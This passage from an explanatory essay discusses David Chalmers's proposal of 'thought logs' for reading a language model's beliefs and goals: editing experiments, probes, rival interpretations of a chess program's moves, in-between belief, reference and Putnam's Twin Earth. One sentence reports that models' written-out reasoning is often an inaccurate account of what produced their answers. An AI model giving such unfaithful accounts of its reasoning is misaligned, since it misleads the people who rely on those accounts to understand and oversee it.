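Current methods provide only parts of such a log. Researchers edited the middle layers of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit hadn't produced a robust belief. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues built a probe that finds names and countries in a model's states and then matches them to produce propositions such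 as "Greg lives in Italy". The probe works only for kinds of proposition chosen in advance. Models can also write out their reasoning in plain language, but this is often an inaccurate account of what led to the answer.

### One move, two logs

There may be too many ways to fill in a thought log. Some of the extra beliefs are harmless because they don't conflict. For example, a system that believes it will rain arguably also believes that it will rain or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the active or most important beliefs.

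It is more serious if two logs contradict each other. Chalmers gives a chess program as an example, and we can construct a rival to his log by reversing both the goal and the judgement:

| | Chalmers's log | Rival log |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | win the game | lose the game |
| Judgement | moving the queen to f8 will probably win | moving the queen to f8 will probably lose |
| Action | moves the queen to f8 | moves the queen to f8 |

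Both logs explain the move. If we also reverse all the other judgements about winning and losing, both logs explain all the other moves too, so we can't use behaviour alone to choose between them.

The natural reply is that an interpretation should also make the system reasonable and fit the causes and effects of its states. Suppose a probe finds a state that is usually high for moves that go on to win, and raising the state for a bad move makes the program play it. If the state means "this move will win", it is usually right and the program picks moves sensibly. Reading it as "this move will lose" would make it nearly always wrong and imply that the program has learned nothing from millions of games, which is a good reason to reject the rival log.

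The same reply helps with Alice. If a state affects what the model writes as Alice but not what it writes as anyone else, we should read it as the model's record of her opinion. This assumes that the model has a view of its own to contrast with hers. A model that always wrote as one character or another might have only such records, and there might then be no fact about which of the recorded opinions was the model's own.

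Other alternative interpretations are harder to rule out. A proxy function that reinterprets every state at once preserves accuracy, coherence and causal role. Chalmers accepts that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate, especially on their own. He reports that philosophers increasingly combine them with theories based on the information a state carries, which work better for perception than for abstract concepts such as democracy. He also thinks some questions about a model's beliefs may have no definite answer. If a model's answer about whether a statement is true changes with the wording of the prompt, the model may be in a state like the one Eric Schwitzgebel, writing about people, calls "in-between believing".

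### Words that refer and states that represent

Whether a model's words refer to anything is a separate question from whether its internal states have definite content. A sentence about Gödel in a history book refers to him, although the book has no internal states that represent anything. A frog has no words, but a signal in its visual system may still be about food.

Critics such as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller doubt that a system trained only on text can connect its words with the world. Herrmann and Levinstein describe Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen as arguing that models can refer, because what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker. This fits Kripke's account of names, since a language model got "Gödel" from people in the chain of speakers that leads back to Gödel. But Kripke added that each new speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did, so someone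 who calls a pet "Gödel" is no longer talking about the logician. Whether a model's words refer may therefore depend on whether the model needs such an intention and, if so, whether it has one.

Even if a language model's words refer to things, its states might be about words instead of the world. A state that has a high value for "Paris is in France" could represent that Paris is in France or that people often write such sentences. Researchers can partly separate these readings by testing the model on popular misconceptions, which people often write even though they are false. Chalmers thinks that models can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill also appeal to structure. They argue that a state gets its meaning from how it relates to the model's other states, so it doesn't need direct contact with things to have meaning.

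Many philosophers think that a state's internal role doesn't settle what the state is about. In 1975, Putnam imagined a distant planet like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. He argued that "water" refers to XYZ there, even when people can't tell the two liquids apart. If nobody on either planet knew any chemistry, both could produce the same texts, and two models trained on them could have the same weights. No probe could find a difference between the models, although on Putnam's view their states might be about different liquids. Chalmers suggests also giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings, or settling for a description that fits both models, such as "the clear liquid around here". An engineer who wants to know whether a model expects a pipe to leak would lose very little by using that description.
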